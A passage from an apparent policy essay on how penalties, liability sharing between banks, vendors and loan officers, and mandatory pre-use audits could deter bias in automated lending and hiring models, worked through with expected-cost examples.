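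One answer is to test before the model makes its first real decision, when there is no past harm to expose. Another is to set lower penalties for banks that test, repair their models and report problems. Suppose such a bank paid $500,000, while a bank that never tested paid $4 million. With a 20% chance of paying, the bank that tested would expect to lose $100,000. With a 5% chance, the other would expect to lose $200,000. Testing would then save money even after its $50,000 cost.

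American law offers only limited protection of this kind. Regulation B has long let lenders keep the results of some self-tests confidential if they correct the problems they find, but this protection does not cover analyses of existing loan files. *Null Compliance* found no federal protection for employers that publish the audits New York City requires. Such protection could also lead a company to buy a weak test to qualify for the lower penalty, so the law would have to specify what counts as a real test, such as a comparison of error rates between groups.

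No one knows how many companies deliberately avoid testing so that they won't learn the results. The evidence is mainly auditors' accounts and missing reports, which could also mean that companies have no model to test. Still, the possibility that companies avoid testing is a good reason to be careful about relying on penalties alone.

### Who takes the blame

A penalty deters only if it reaches someone who can prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

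The loan officer is in this position, signing the refusal without having chosen the model, its training data or the layout of the screen. If half of a $2 million penalty fell on officers through dismissals and lost bonuses, the bank would face only $1 million. With a d of 0.4 and a p of 0.10, the bank would save $40,000 by taking care, less than the $50,000 that care costs. The officers would have a strong motive to prevent the harm but no means of testing the model. They might protect themselves by following every recommendation, since a refusal that matches the score is easier to defend, or by approving more women at random.

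Officers should still be responsible for their own mistakes, such as ignoring clear evidence that an applicant can repay. But the penalty for a biased model should fall mainly on whoever can test and change it most cheaply, which may be the bank or the vendor. Each has an incentive to blame the other. Workday says that employers made the decisions, and an employer could reply that it never saw how the software ranked people.

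Under Colorado's new law, a court in a discrimination case must divide the fault between the developer of a model and the company that used it, according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the company used the model as intended and the model materially influenced the decision. Neither side can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other, as a powerful vendor might otherwise do to make small employers pay for its mistakes. The law also states that using a model does not excuse discrimination.

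The same law is meant to give human reviewers real control. A reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, know the main factors behind the model's output, consider the primary evidence, and avoid defaulting to the output. These conditions make it fairer to hold a reviewer responsible. But a company has to offer the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", and a reviewer who meets every condition can still miss a pattern that appears only across hundreds of files.

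Dividing fault can also weaken deterrence. If the bank and the vendor each expect to pay half the penalty, neither may find a $50,000 test worthwhile, even though a party facing the whole penalty would. They could share the cost of the test, but they would have to agree to do so before any harm occurred.

### Requiring audits before use

A regulator can require a bank to test its model before using it and fine the bank for skipping the test. This requirement is easier to enforce than liability for bias because an inspector only has to ask for the report. Testing also removes all risk of the fine, so the bank will comply if p × F > c, where p is the chance of being checked, F is the fine and c is the cost of the test. If the test costs $50,000 and p is 0.10, a fine of just over $500,000 is enough. If the regulator checks every lender, the fine only has to be slightly more than $50,000.

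Requiring a test ensures that the bank pays for one, but not that the test finds anything. If the test lowers the chance of harm by 0.4, society pays $125,000 in testing costs for each harmful model it prevents. If the test lowers the chance by only 0.02, the cost is $2.5 million. The value of a testing requirement, like that of a penalty for harm, therefore depends on whether a test can find the bias.

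| | Audit before use | Audit after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Which lenders it reaches | Every lender the rule covers | Mostly lenders that someone complains about |
| Evidence | Invented or old applications | Real decisions and some repayments |
| Risk to a lender that looks for bias | Low, since there are no victims yet | High, since the results may support a lawsuit |
| What it can miss | Biases that appear only in use | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

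New York City's experience shows how a testing rule can fail even when the tests are simple. The city let employers decide whether the rule applied to them, rarely checked on them, and did not require them to act on a bad result. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are more demanding, but those for hiring and credit models do not start until December 2027. Colorado repealed its preventive duties before they took effect.

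Shavell's case for combining the two approaches fits biased models well. A test before use can remove the biases that people know how to find, and an audit after harm can check whether the test was done honestly and look for biases that appeared later. Random inspections would help with both. In the first example, where care lowers the chance of harm by 0.4, taking care saves the bank money once p exceeds 6.25%. If p is 5% from complaints alone, also inspecting a random 2% of lenders would raise it to about 6.9% if the inspectors always found the harm. If they found it only half the time, p would be about 5.95%, and the bank would still save money by not taking care.
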